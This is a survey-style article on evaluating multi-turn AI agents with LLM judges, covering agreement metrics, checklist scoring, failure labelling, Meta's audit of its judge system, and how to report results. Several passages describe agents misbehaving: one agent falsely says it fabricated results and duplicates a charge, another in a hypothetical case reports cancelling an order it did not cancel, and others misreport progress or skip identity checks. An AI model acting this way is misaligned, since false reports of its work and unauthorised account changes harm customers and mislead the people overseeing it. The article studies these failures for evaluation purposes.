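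This weakens Husain's case against middle values, because a rater who wants to answer "both" isn't necessarily avoiding a decision. But it doesn't favour five-point ratings, since a rater who finds both 3 and 4 reasonable faces the same forced choice. Husain's remedy of putting one person in charge of the standard can also solve the problem if that person writes down how to treat ambiguous cases.

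If a third answer is allowed besides pass and fail, testers have to choose how to count it when they measure agreement. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a judge each make 100 decisions and can answer "cannot assess". They agree 60% of the time if that answer counts as a separate category, 70% if it counts as a fail, and 71% if testers exclude every case where either of them gave it. These percentages measure different things, so testers have to state which one they are reporting.

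### One agreement figure under five names

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly study how researchers show that a judge's verdicts are reliable. They reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers often report several agreement statistics without explaining their choices. On pass/fail data, five common statistics (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation) are mathematically identical, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. On graded scores, the correlations differ.

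Cohen's kappa adds some information because it falls below phi when the judge and the human rater pass different shares of conversations. But neither statistic shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. The lenient judge below comes from the paper, with its labels changed to pass and fail, and the strict judge is its mirror image.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 30 |
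| Human passes, judge fails | 10 | 20 |
| Human fails, judge passes | 20 | 10 |
| Both fail | 30 | 40 |
| Measured success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Phi | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The human rater passed half of the conversations in both cases, so one judge overstates the success rate by 10 points and the other understates it by 10. Readers can tell the direction of the error only from the four counts.

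Either judge would also make a real improvement look smaller. The lenient judge passes 80% of good conversations and 40% of bad ones. If a new version turns 10 bad conversations in every 100 into good ones, the measured success rate rises by 10 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 4 points instead of 10. The strict judge passes 60% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones, which also gives 4 points. Detecting a 4-point change takes about six times as many conversations as detecting a 10-point change. Using the same judge for both versions therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, even if the judge's strictness never changes.

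The wording of a yes-or-no question can cause errors too. A consistent judge that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that language models often fail this test on moral questions. Testers could check their own criteria the same way, for example by asking separately whether the agent resolved the problem and whether it left the problem unresolved.

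### Many small questions

A third approach builds a graded score from many yes-or-no questions, as in Husain's count of expected facts. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a general method.

People first divide each quality into parts. For the fluency of a summary, these include formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They write a question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and a language model adds variations and more specific versions. Another step removes questions that are redundant, belong to a different quality or would raise the score of a bad text. The judge answers the remaining questions, about 25 for each quality, and the score is the share of yes answers.

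Adding answers together can make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose that any two answers about the same text have a correlation of only 0.1, and that this correlation comes from the text's real quality. The reliability of a single answer is then 0.1, but for k answers together it is

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

This gives 0.53 for 10 questions and 0.69 for 20, enough to beat a perfect verdict at a 50% success rate. *SCALES* (2026), a system that uses CheckEval's questions, calls this effect an "error buffer" because a judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread every related one.

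Scoring many answers does not protect against error when one misunderstanding affects many of them. The answers then agree because they share the mistake, which makes the score look more reliable than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend calculating margins of error from whole items instead of individual answers. With 20 answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, treating every answer as independent would make the margin too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

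Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval with 12 judge models on two sets of texts that people had already rated, SummEval (news summaries) and Topical-Chat (single replies in a conversation). They compared the results with ratings from G-Eval. They reported agreement between judges as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic.

| Average result | G-Eval ratings | CheckEval |
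|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings, SummEval | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human ratings, Topical-Chat | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between judges (alpha), SummEval | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between judges (alpha), Topical-Chat | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between judges (kappa), SummEval | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between judges (kappa), Topical-Chat | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The checklist improved the judges' agreement with people only moderately, and the gain varied by model. On SummEval, GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large's rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. On Topical-Chat, Mistral-Small did worse with the checklist than with ratings.

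The much larger gain in agreement between judges is harder to interpret. Alpha and kappa are almost identical on yes-or-no data, and CheckEval's match to two decimal places, so they were probably calculated from individual answers rather than final scores. G-Eval's were calculated from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 or similar, where exact matches are harder to achieve. The two statistics also differ widely on these ratings, with an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.51 for the largest open models on Topical-Chat. Lee and colleagues report that a further test showed the answer format wasn't the only reason for the gain, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the statistic.

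### What depends on the questions

Small changes to the checklist made little difference. When Lee and colleagues left out the language model's additional questions, the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on Topical-Chat. Removing a few redundant questions by hand barely changed the correlations.

The choice of what to ask matters more. When language models chose the parts of each quality themselves, they often misread the criteria, for example by confusing coherence with fluency, so the team left that step to people. Even people's checklist scores differed somewhat from the original human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69 in a test on 20 summaries. A reliable checklist can therefore measure something slightly different from overall quality.

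One Topical-Chat example shows how easy questions can raise a score. The speakers are discussing a concert so bad that audience members sued the band, and the system replies that it has heard this before and thinks it was "really cool". The reply scores 0.88 on the naturalness checklist because it avoids repetition, jargon and grammatical mistakes and fails only the question about relevance. The human raters also considered it fully natural, so the score is right for naturalness, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of whether the reply makes sense.

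When all questions have equal weight, adding questions about grammar makes grammar count for more, even if nobody intended that. Questions with little connection to the outcome can also weaken the total, as Chen and colleagues found with their sales ratings. *SCALES* instead learns from examples how to combine the answers into a judgment, and shows users which questions influenced it most. This can correct poor weights, but the result depends on the examples people supply. How the marks are combined can matter a great deal, since EMPA's score responded to a changed persona much more often than a simple total of the same marks did.

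BinEval, the method Cho, Chawla and colleagues present in *Ask, Don't Judge*, goes further than CheckEval by having a language model write all the questions. It turns the task description into a list of explicit requirements, then breaks each requirement into yes-or-no questions, which the judge answers separately. According to *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, Lex's notes on the paper, BinEval with a Claude model as judge reached an average correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on SummEval, the best in the comparison.

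Asking several yes-or-no questions about each quality worked particularly well for factual consistency, where each question can address a specific kind of error. It did worse than G-Eval on relevance, a broad judgment that is hard to divide into parts. Revising the prompts in response to wrong answers improved the results for the other three qualities but not for relevance. An older method, UniEval, asks only one yes-or-no question per quality, and its correlation with human ratings of fluency was close to zero in one comparison. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking several questions, not from the yes-or-no format alone.

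BinEval's scores were also more sensitive, at least for summaries. Other judges gave most summaries nearly the top score, while BinEval's scores followed the spread of the human ratings more closely and separated borderline summaries from clearly bad ones.

Long conversations are harder to evaluate, and neither method's main tests included them. Lee and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no answer becomes less adequate as texts get longer, because the first half may be clear and the second half confused. This can easily happen in a support conversation of thirty turns. Testers could ask about each stage separately, such as whether the agent identified the customer correctly and whether it explained the refund, but they would need different questions for different tasks.

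Agreement on rare criteria needs to be checked separately. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which a judge agrees well with people on a criterion that applies to 80% of items (kappa 0.9) and poorly on one that applies to 5% (kappa 0.2). Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two values gives 0.55. If the rare criterion is whether the agent did harm, the pooled figure would not show that the judge is bad at recognising harm.

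Checklists may help capable judges less. *SESSE* (2026) builds its questions from a particular judge's mistakes on practice examples. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two replies, capable judges were not significantly more or less accurate with these questions than when they reasoned step by step and gave one overall answer. The questions also showed why a judge preferred a reply and exposed some faults in the benchmark. They were less useful for code and reasoning, where a judge may have to check whether the whole solution works. One version of the method needs about 282 model calls per example, and testers must build new questions whenever they change the judge or the subject.

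## How are failures sorted into categories, and can the labels be trusted?

Testers sort failures into categories so that developers know what to repair. One failure can belong in several categories, because a label can describe what happened, why it happened or who has to fix it.

Banerjee and colleagues give an example from CRM-Agent-Bench. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took a simulated customer's payment of $15.50, awarded 155 loyalty points and reported them correctly. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier results, and later ran the whole checkout again, which left a balance of 310 points.

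A label for what happened would be "wrong final state", because this conversation failed only the loyalty balance check. A label for the cause might be that the agent gave up a true statement under pressure. The agent's developers are the obvious people to fix this, although a payment tool that refused duplicates would also have prevented the damage.

### Fixed rules for where a run stopped

Labels for what happened, such as EMPA's split between harmful replies and running out of turns, are usually the easiest to assign. Sometimes a program can do it without a judge. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, adapted 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. In the hardest version, the agent has no tools and must work through six simulated colleagues, each of whom can do part of the job and none of whom announces which part. A program gives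 each failed run the first label that fits:

- Never requested: the agent attempted no action, lacked a necessary fact and never approached anyone who had it.
- Requested but not obtained: the agent approached the right colleague but did not get the fact.
- Obtained but not delivered: the agent had every fact and still attempted no action.
- Delivered but incorrect: the agent attempted an action, but it was wrong or incomplete, or the agent did something extra.
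- Correct but unconfirmed: the agent took all the right actions and the task failed anyway.

These rules always give the same label to the same run. In the version with six colleagues, 118 of 216 runs failed, and 72 of the failures were "requested but not obtained". But the agent may have asked badly, or the simulated colleague may have answered badly. The rules can't distinguish the two, so a developer may not know what to repair. Hsu and Lu therefore use the labels only to show where a run stopped and don't blame the agent for the 72 failures.

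### One label per failure

For the categories to add up to the total number of failures, each failed conversation must have only one label, even if several things went wrong. Banerjee and colleagues' program goes through its checks in a fixed order and labels the conversation by the first check it fails. Required actions come first, followed by forbidden actions, the final state, the details entered in tools, the reply, the order of actions and, last, damage to protected records. Under this rule, a missing or incorrect action was the largest category for all 16 systems, with 54 to 157 failures per system.

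In a hypothetical failure, a customer asks an agent to cancel order 18. The agent instead cancels order 81, which belongs to someone else, and reports that order 18 is cancelled. It has missed the required action, damaged a protected record and given a false reply. CRM-Agent-Bench would label this failure a missing action because that category comes before the other two in its sequence. If damage came first, the same failure would be labelled as damage.

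Now suppose that 40 conversations fail in these combinations:

| Failed checks | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Required action only | 12 |
| Required action, protected record and reply | 10 |
| Required action and reply | 8 |
| Protected record and reply | 4 |
| Reply only | 6 |

The totals depend on the order:

| Label | Action, reply, damage | Damage, action, reply | All failed checks counted |
|---|---|---|---|
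| Missing action | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| False reply | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Damage to a protected record | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The first column follows the CRM-Agent-Bench order and contains no damage at all, although 14 conversations damaged someone's records.

The real results have the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 Nano failed a check for forbidden actions or damage on 25 of the 165 tasks that included such a check. No system had more than 15 failures labeled as either, so at least ten of GPT-4.1 Nano's 25 failures are in other categories.

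Banerjee and colleagues also publish overlapping counts for 650 runs in which the reply was acceptable but another check failed. The agent omitted a required operation in 508 of them and failed the check on the details entered in 399. The label "missing action" covers 78% of these failures if actions are checked first, but at most 251 of them, or 39%, if details are checked first. Part of the overlap is automatic, because an omitted operation has no correct details either.

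When a failure fits more than one category, the order of precedence among categories can decide a study's main finding. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had twelve models solve maths problems in eleven languages and used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for evidence of several kinds of error. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct and a later mistake affects the steps after it. A model that identifies a change of rate and then drops it fits both descriptions, and half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category.

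Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when the program tested for drift first. Across the six possible orders, collapse made up 26% to 76% of failures. These failures did not occur in conversations, but test order can change the failure counts in the same way in any evaluation that tests for overlapping categories in sequence.

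Testers can avoid the problem by allowing several labels. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists 18 possible failures, each with its own yes-or-no decision. Its reference labels include a failure if either of two annotators found it. This catches failures that one annotator missed, but also keeps any that either annotator marked by mistake.

Raters are less likely to agree exactly when each failure can have several labels. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures in teams of AI agents. All three chose the same main category in 86% of cases but the same full set of categories in only 52%. The gap is much smaller after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.62 for the main category and 0.57 for the full set), because raters are less likely to match on a full set by luck. They agreed least on repeated or stalled progress (0.37), a kind of failure that often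 ends in a timeout.

### Meta's seven end states

Labelling failures by who must fix them matters most when two organisations share the work. Meta operates agents that answer customers on behalf of other businesses, using each business's catalogue, price list and written procedures. If an agent can't say whether a shop delivers to Norway, Meta can repair the agent only if the shop supplied that information. Otherwise, Meta can only ask the shop for it.

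*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, which Meta published in September 2026, therefore separates two kinds of gap. A model gap means the agent had what it needed and still fell short. A knowledge gap means the business's data lacked the answer. Each conversation ends in exactly one of seven states:

- full resolution
- partial resolution
- an invalid conversation, such as spam, that the agent handled well
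- an unfinished conversation that the agent handled well
- a model gap only
- a knowledge gap only
- both gaps

Spam and abandoned chats thus don't automatically count against the agent. Meta reports two main rates:

model success rate = 1 − share of conversations with a model gap

knowledge coverage rate = 1 − share of conversations with a knowledge gap

Suppose a customer asks a lamp shop's agent whether a lamp comes in green and whether the shop delivers to Norway. The agent says there is no green version, although the catalogue lists one, which is a model gap. The shop's data don't mention Norway, which is a gap in the shop's data. The conversation therefore lowers both rates. If the shop adds its delivery countries and the agent uses them correctly, only the model gap remains.

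Separate LLM judges share the task of choosing among the seven states. Each answers one yes-or-no question, and all use the same stored copy of the business's facts. The system first checks whether the customer's request was clear and whether the agent understood it and dealt properly with spam. For valid conversations, three groups of judges then work in parallel. One looks for faults in the agent, such as invented facts, wrong actions and broken procedures. Another looks for missing or contradictory business data, and the third checks whether the agent finished the task, handed it over well or offered a useful alternative.

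Explicit rules combine the answers. In simplified form:

model gap = invented fact OR wrong action OR broken procedure OR another agent fault

knowledge gap = missing data OR contradictory data

model gap only = model gap AND NOT knowledge gap

Further rules determine which state takes precedence when the answers conflict. Because the rules are separate from the judges, Meta can redefine a category without rewriting a judge's instructions. But according to the paper, redefining a category can also change the reported rates even when the conversations stay the same.

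The last rule shows why blame is hard to assign. Errors accumulate under any AND rule, and here a mistake about either gap makes the label "model gap only" wrong.

### An audit that found no signal

Meta measures the quality of its labels with the net detection rate (NDR), which the statistician Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950:

NDR = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

For model gaps, the true-positive rate is the share of conversations with a gap in which the system reports one, and the false-positive rate is the share of conversations without a gap in which it reports one. The NDR is 1 for perfect labels, 0 for labels no better than chance, and negative when the system reports gaps more often in conversations without one than in conversations with one.

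The NDR also determines how much of a real change appears in the results:

reported rate = false-positive rate + NDR × true rate

With an NDR of 0.55, a real 10-point drop in the rate of model gaps appears as a 5.5-point drop. The lenient and strict judges in the earlier example both had an NDR of 0.40, so each showed a 10-point improvement as 4 points. Testers can correct the reported rate if they know both error rates, but the correction involves dividing by 0.55, which also magnifies random variation. They would therefore need about 3.3 times as many conversations for the same precision.

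All this assumes the error rates stay constant. If a new version of the agent makes subtler mistakes, the judges may catch fewer of them, and the agent will seem to have improved. Meta therefore remeasures the NDR whenever the agent, the customers, the guidelines or the judges change.

Auditors compared the system's labels with human labels that a separate group had reviewed:

| Audit | NDR for model gaps | NDR for knowledge gaps |
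|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in use for over a year, helping human reviewers, by the time of the first audit. The measurements for each component looked acceptable, but the system as a whole did no better than chance on model gaps. The reviewers had apparently been making up for its errors.

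The paper doesn't explain why judges that were acceptable individually were useless when combined. Joining judges with OR adds up their false alarms, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Suppose five judges each catch 60% of their own kind of fault and raise false alarms 5% of the time, which gives each an NDR of 0.55. If their errors are independent, the combination catches 67% of conversations with a single fault and raises a false alarm in 23% of sound ones, so its NDR falls only to about 0.45. The team tests new judges on a fixed set of examples, while the audit used live conversations, so the audit may have included cases that those tests did not cover.

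Meta addressed this by examining disagreements between human reviewers and the judge. A human reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's label. If the two labels differ, a more experienced reviewer reads both and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The team may then correct the label, rewrite the guideline or change the judge. The human labels also needed improvement. On one product, human labellers had found only 24% of knowledge gaps, and this rose to 81% after an investigation.

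A continuous series for one agent in one region is less tidy. The judge's NDR for model gaps rose by 0.55 over four and a half months, but scores were mostly flat over the next ten weeks. The NDR for knowledge gaps fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the human reviewers' labels matched the auditors' on every measure. The team treats the reviewers' NDR from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, which is sensible because an audit that never finds a disagreement may no longer be an independent check.

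The studies were observational. Guidelines, judges, raters' training and the audited samples all changed during the same months, so nobody can tell which change helped. The figures come from one company and have no confidence intervals, and the team also revised its expert labels during the studies. The judges and auditors relied on the same guidelines and reviews of disagreements, so some of the rise from −0.022 to 0.550 could reflect habits they had come to share. Even so, the first audit is strong evidence that testers have to check the final label itself, because checks on its components can miss a complete failure.

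People and the judge together were more accurate than either alone. On whether one agent had completed its task, the combined process was right 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. For a second agent, the figures were 82%, 75% and 75%.

### Agreement on the outcome but not the cause

Raters who agree on whether something failed often disagree on why. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) examined the grading criteria in medical benchmarks, using five language models to label flaws such as being vague, too rigid or made up of several requirements. Models agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88, but much less on which criteria were flawed, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the flaw.

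Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. One judge considered 1.6% of the rubrics easy to game, while another considered 41.9% easy to game. With rates that far apart, the highest possible kappa is 0.04, even if the strict judge also flags every rubric the lenient judge does. Any headline such as "42% of rubrics are easy to game" would therefore depend mainly on the choice of judge. No people labelled the flaws, so there is no way to tell from the study which judge was closest to the truth.

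One flaw clearly affected scores. Some criteria give full points for meeting "at least one of the following". When Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate items with partial credit and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

Beesetty found a similar divide in the maths study. Native speakers judged 179 of the answers and agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.93). Their agreement with the model on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse was barely above chance (kappa 0.09).

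However, a second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first on this category (0.66). The speakers had received a narrower definition than the model had, along with an example and a yes-or-no question. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The original labels were poor mainly because of the prompt, which is much easier to fix than the model.

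Checking the disagreements also revealed a fault in the test. The Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems omitted an essential clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one in the answer key. The judge labeled the resulting errors as reasoning failures.

Labels for observable events tend to be more reliable. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges agreed 93% to 97% of the time on whether a team had shared information late, never shared it or ignored it. They agreed 80% of the time on "wrong reasoning", with a kappa of just 0.17. *ATBench* (2026) tested three graduate students on 50 unsafe agent runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm it could cause, but 67% for how the agent had failed. The best model got only 16.5% of the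 failure labels right.

Agreement on causes is sometimes higher. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for agreement between a person and a language model in naming failures. Because agreement varies between studies, testers have to measure it for their own categories.

### Finding the decisive step

In a long conversation, knowing where things went wrong can be more useful than naming the failure. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collected 170 failed runs, including 39 by GPT-4o on τ-bench retail tasks. It labeled each run with the step where the agent made the first error it never recovered from, and with one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the user's goal or a system failure. Three annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs (average kappa 0.89), but annotation took 20 minutes or more per run.

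Their automatic method first has a language model write specific conditions from the company policy, the tool descriptions and the run so far. For example, if the agent tells the customer that 11 T-shirts are available, that number must match the tool's result. A program or another model checks the conditions at each step, and a judge uses the list of violations to choose the decisive step and the cause. These are the best results for each group of runs, with GPT-5 as the judge:

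| Failed runs | Median number of steps | Correct step | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier studies | 10 | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| τ-bench retail | 36 | 42.7% | 47.0% |

The list of violations helped the judge on τ-bench, where it found only 30% of the decisive steps without the list. But breaking down the τ-bench average by cause shows that, with or without the list, the judge identified none of the failures that occurred because the agent lacked information from the user. This was the most common cause, accounting for a third of the failures.

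Newer models are still unreliable at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on failures by teams of agents. The best model found the decisive step in 52% of short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. Naming the responsible agent was easier, with best results of 67% on short runs and 82% on long ones. The percentages for long runs come from only 28 cases, so small differences between models there mean little.

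Part of the difficulty may be getting the answer out of the model. The team trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models as they processed failed runs. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a classifier found the decisive step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. However, the team trained the classifiers on runs with known answers and did not test them on the largest models.

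There may also be no single correct step to blame for a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an error as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Suppose an agent misreads an order number in its fourth reply and ignores the customer's correction in its ninth. Fixing either reply might have saved the conversation. Benchmarks conventionally label the earliest such error as the answer, so a judge that picks the ninth reply is marked wrong, though its answer could still help a developer.

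Even people don't always choose the same step. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators agreed on the step in 74% of failures. Barke and colleagues also found a run in which an earlier benchmark had marked an error that the agents later recovered from. Because people apply different definitions, an automatic method can't be expected to match the answer key every time.

### Failures caused by the test

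The simulated user can cause a failure by making the task impossible, as it did in 6% to 13% of conversations in τ²-Bench. Such failures don't belong in any category of agent error. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports a check for them in a newer test, in which an agent serves bank customers and has to search about 700 documents for the rules. Two annotators labelled every message from the simulated customer, played by GPT-5.2, in 194 conversations, and found errors that could have prevented success in 4 of them (2%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%.

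The best system in that test passed about 26% of its conversations, so errors by the simulated customer could explain only a very small share of its failures. For an agent that passes 96%, errors in the same 2% of conversations could account for half of the failures.

Shi and colleagues also used language models to explain the failures and group the explanations. In about 23% of failures the agent searched inefficiently or made unjustified assumptions, and in 14.5% it mishandled interactions between the bank's products. In 5% it did things in the wrong order, for example by opening a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, which the bank refuses while a dispute is pending. In 4% it believed a customer's false claim without checking it. Even if these groups don't overlap, they cover less than half of the failures.

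Barke and colleagues have a category for infrastructure faults, such as a server that stops responding, but the evidence can be misleading. In one cloud incident, a database query failed because the service was unavailable. The automatic checks mostly concerned how the agent had chosen and written the query, so the evidence suggested that the agent had made a mistake.

A timeout is especially ambiguous because a looping agent and a stalled server produce the same ending. Banerjee and colleagues therefore sort timeouts by cause. If a person confirms that the agent was making no progress, the conversation counts as a failure. Infrastructure faults count as neither passes nor failures, and the team reports what share of the scheduled tasks received a valid verdict. Their main results contain no timeouts of either kind. Hsu and Lu avoided the question by allowing 300 turns, while their longest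 run took 150.

Leaving out conversations that hit infrastructure faults could make an agent look better than it is. Longer conversations involve more requests to the server, so they have more chances to hit a fault, and they are probably also harder.

Testers can instead rerun the affected conversations, as Banerjee and colleagues did when they compared two simulated customers. With GPT-6 Luna as the customer, they reran 285 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,665 conversations after service errors and similar faults. Gemini's final success rate was 82.5%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 5's 81.6%. If the team had counted those 285 conversations as failures, Gemini's rate would have been about 68%, and the comparison would have measured the service's reliability more than the agent's ability.

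A bank choosing a supplier might still want the lower figure, as with the unanswered calls in VAmoS Bench. But it would need the two kinds of failure listed separately, because a better prompt won't fix a server fault. If the cause of some timeouts is unknown, testers can calculate the success rate twice, counting those timeouts first as failures and then as passes. If 400 of 500 conversations pass, 80 fail and 20 time out for unknown reasons, the true rate is between 80% and 84%.

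## What should a report of results show?

A report that gives two success rates, 80% and 84%, and notes 20 unexplained timeouts is more informative than one that gives a single figure, but it takes longer to read. How much detail to include depends on the reader. A manager deciding on a release has to know whether the agent meets limits the company set beforehand. A developer needs the causes and transcripts of the failures. A buyer or regulator mainly needs to know how often the agent does serious harm, and may not care whether its other failures were timeouts or insufficient help.

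The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. The institute analysed 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. A pass rate counts those attempts as failures, even though they don't show that the agent lacked the skill.

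### One pass rate with four slices

Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, keep a single pass rate for voice agents and publish details beside it. They grade faults on five levels: cosmetic, degraded experience, functional failure, material risk and critical failure. The rule for each call is

pass = caller's goal achieved AND no fault at level 3 or above

Each agent takes 306 simulated calls to a billing line. The best of 13 configurations scored 44.8%, which Baali and Raj report with its 95% interval (39.3% to 50.4%) and the number of calls. They then give the pass rate for four slices of the same calls and never recombine them:

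- Behaviour: clean audio and a reference voice (24 calls)
- Robustness: telephone-quality or noisy audio (204 calls)
- Identity: genuine account holders and impostors (18 calls)
- Fairness: the group of speakers with the lowest pass rate (75 to 81 calls)

Readers can see from the sample sizes that some slices support only weak conclusions. The best configuration passed 7 of its 18 identity calls (39%), with a 95% interval of 20% to 61%.

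The score also covers faults that don't appear in a transcript, such as long silences. A third of the failed calls failed only on timing, and ignoring timing would raise the average score by 24 points. But neither the score nor the slices give the rate of critical failures, such as changing an account before verifying the caller. Critical failures appear only as event counts in a larger table.

| Model behind the agent | Score | Score if only levels 4 and 5 fail a call | Critical events |
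|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (longest pause before replying) | 45 | 58 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 56 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 65 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-32B beat both Claude models on the main score despite 80 critical events. The Claude agents failed mostly because they replied too slowly, and some of the delay came from the server that connected them to the test. A bank would probably prefer a slow agent to one that skips identity checks.

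Baali and Raj's results contradict their claim that the order of the configurations is stable whichever levels count as failing a call. If only levels 4 and 5 counted, Haiku would rise from sixth place to first and Sonnet from joint tenth to second. The correlation between this ranking and the original is only about 0.5.

### A profile of twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report a profile of each agent. By reliability they mean that an agent behaves dependably, which is different from the reliability of a score. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

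- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same
- Robustness: how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have different wording
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and how far it is from the outcome on average
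- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. Agents C and D, which both succeeded in 80% of trials, would score 0.36 and 1, respectively. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so this metric means little without the success rate. Estimates from a few runs are too high on average. With five runs per task, as in this study, agent C would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

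The team tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others, although success rates rose much more. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still failed when the same instruction was worded differently. Newer models gave more realistic estimates of their confidence and broke fewer rules. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

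Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would otherwise do well. They calculate safety as

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This is still an average, so two severe violations in 100 tasks give the same 0.98 as eight minor ones. Readers need the frequency and the severity separately, and the paper gives both. It also counts violations by type on the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common. An LLM judge found the violations, however, and the study used only one harness for each benchmark, so another harness could give a different profile.

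### Deductions by type in EverydayBench

The profile shows how an agent behaves across runs but not what a developer should fix. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of lost points alongside the strict success rates for EverydayBench. They counted every part of the finished work that scored below 5 out of 5, and an LLM judge assigned each one a failure type. The table compares four high-scoring configurations with six cheap ones.

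| Deductions per 100 parts | High-scoring | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a need the user hadn't stated | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Research | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Final files | 11.3 | 21.4 |

One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and asked GPT-6 Sol to check the market. It noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't check whether local rules allowed such rentals. In other cases, an agent found something the user needed to know but left it out of the final files. Per 100 parts, the high-scoring group had 7.5 deductions for missed checks and 9.0 for omitted findings. A developer would address missed checks with better planning, and omitted findings by having the agent compare its notes with its files at the end.

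The totals count every deduction once, so they understate the difference in quality. In the high-scoring group, 72% of deductions were for parts that scored 4, compared with 44% in the low-cost group. The labels matched human labels in 92 of 100 cases, but the team had used the same cases to define the failure types, so agreement on new cases may be lower.

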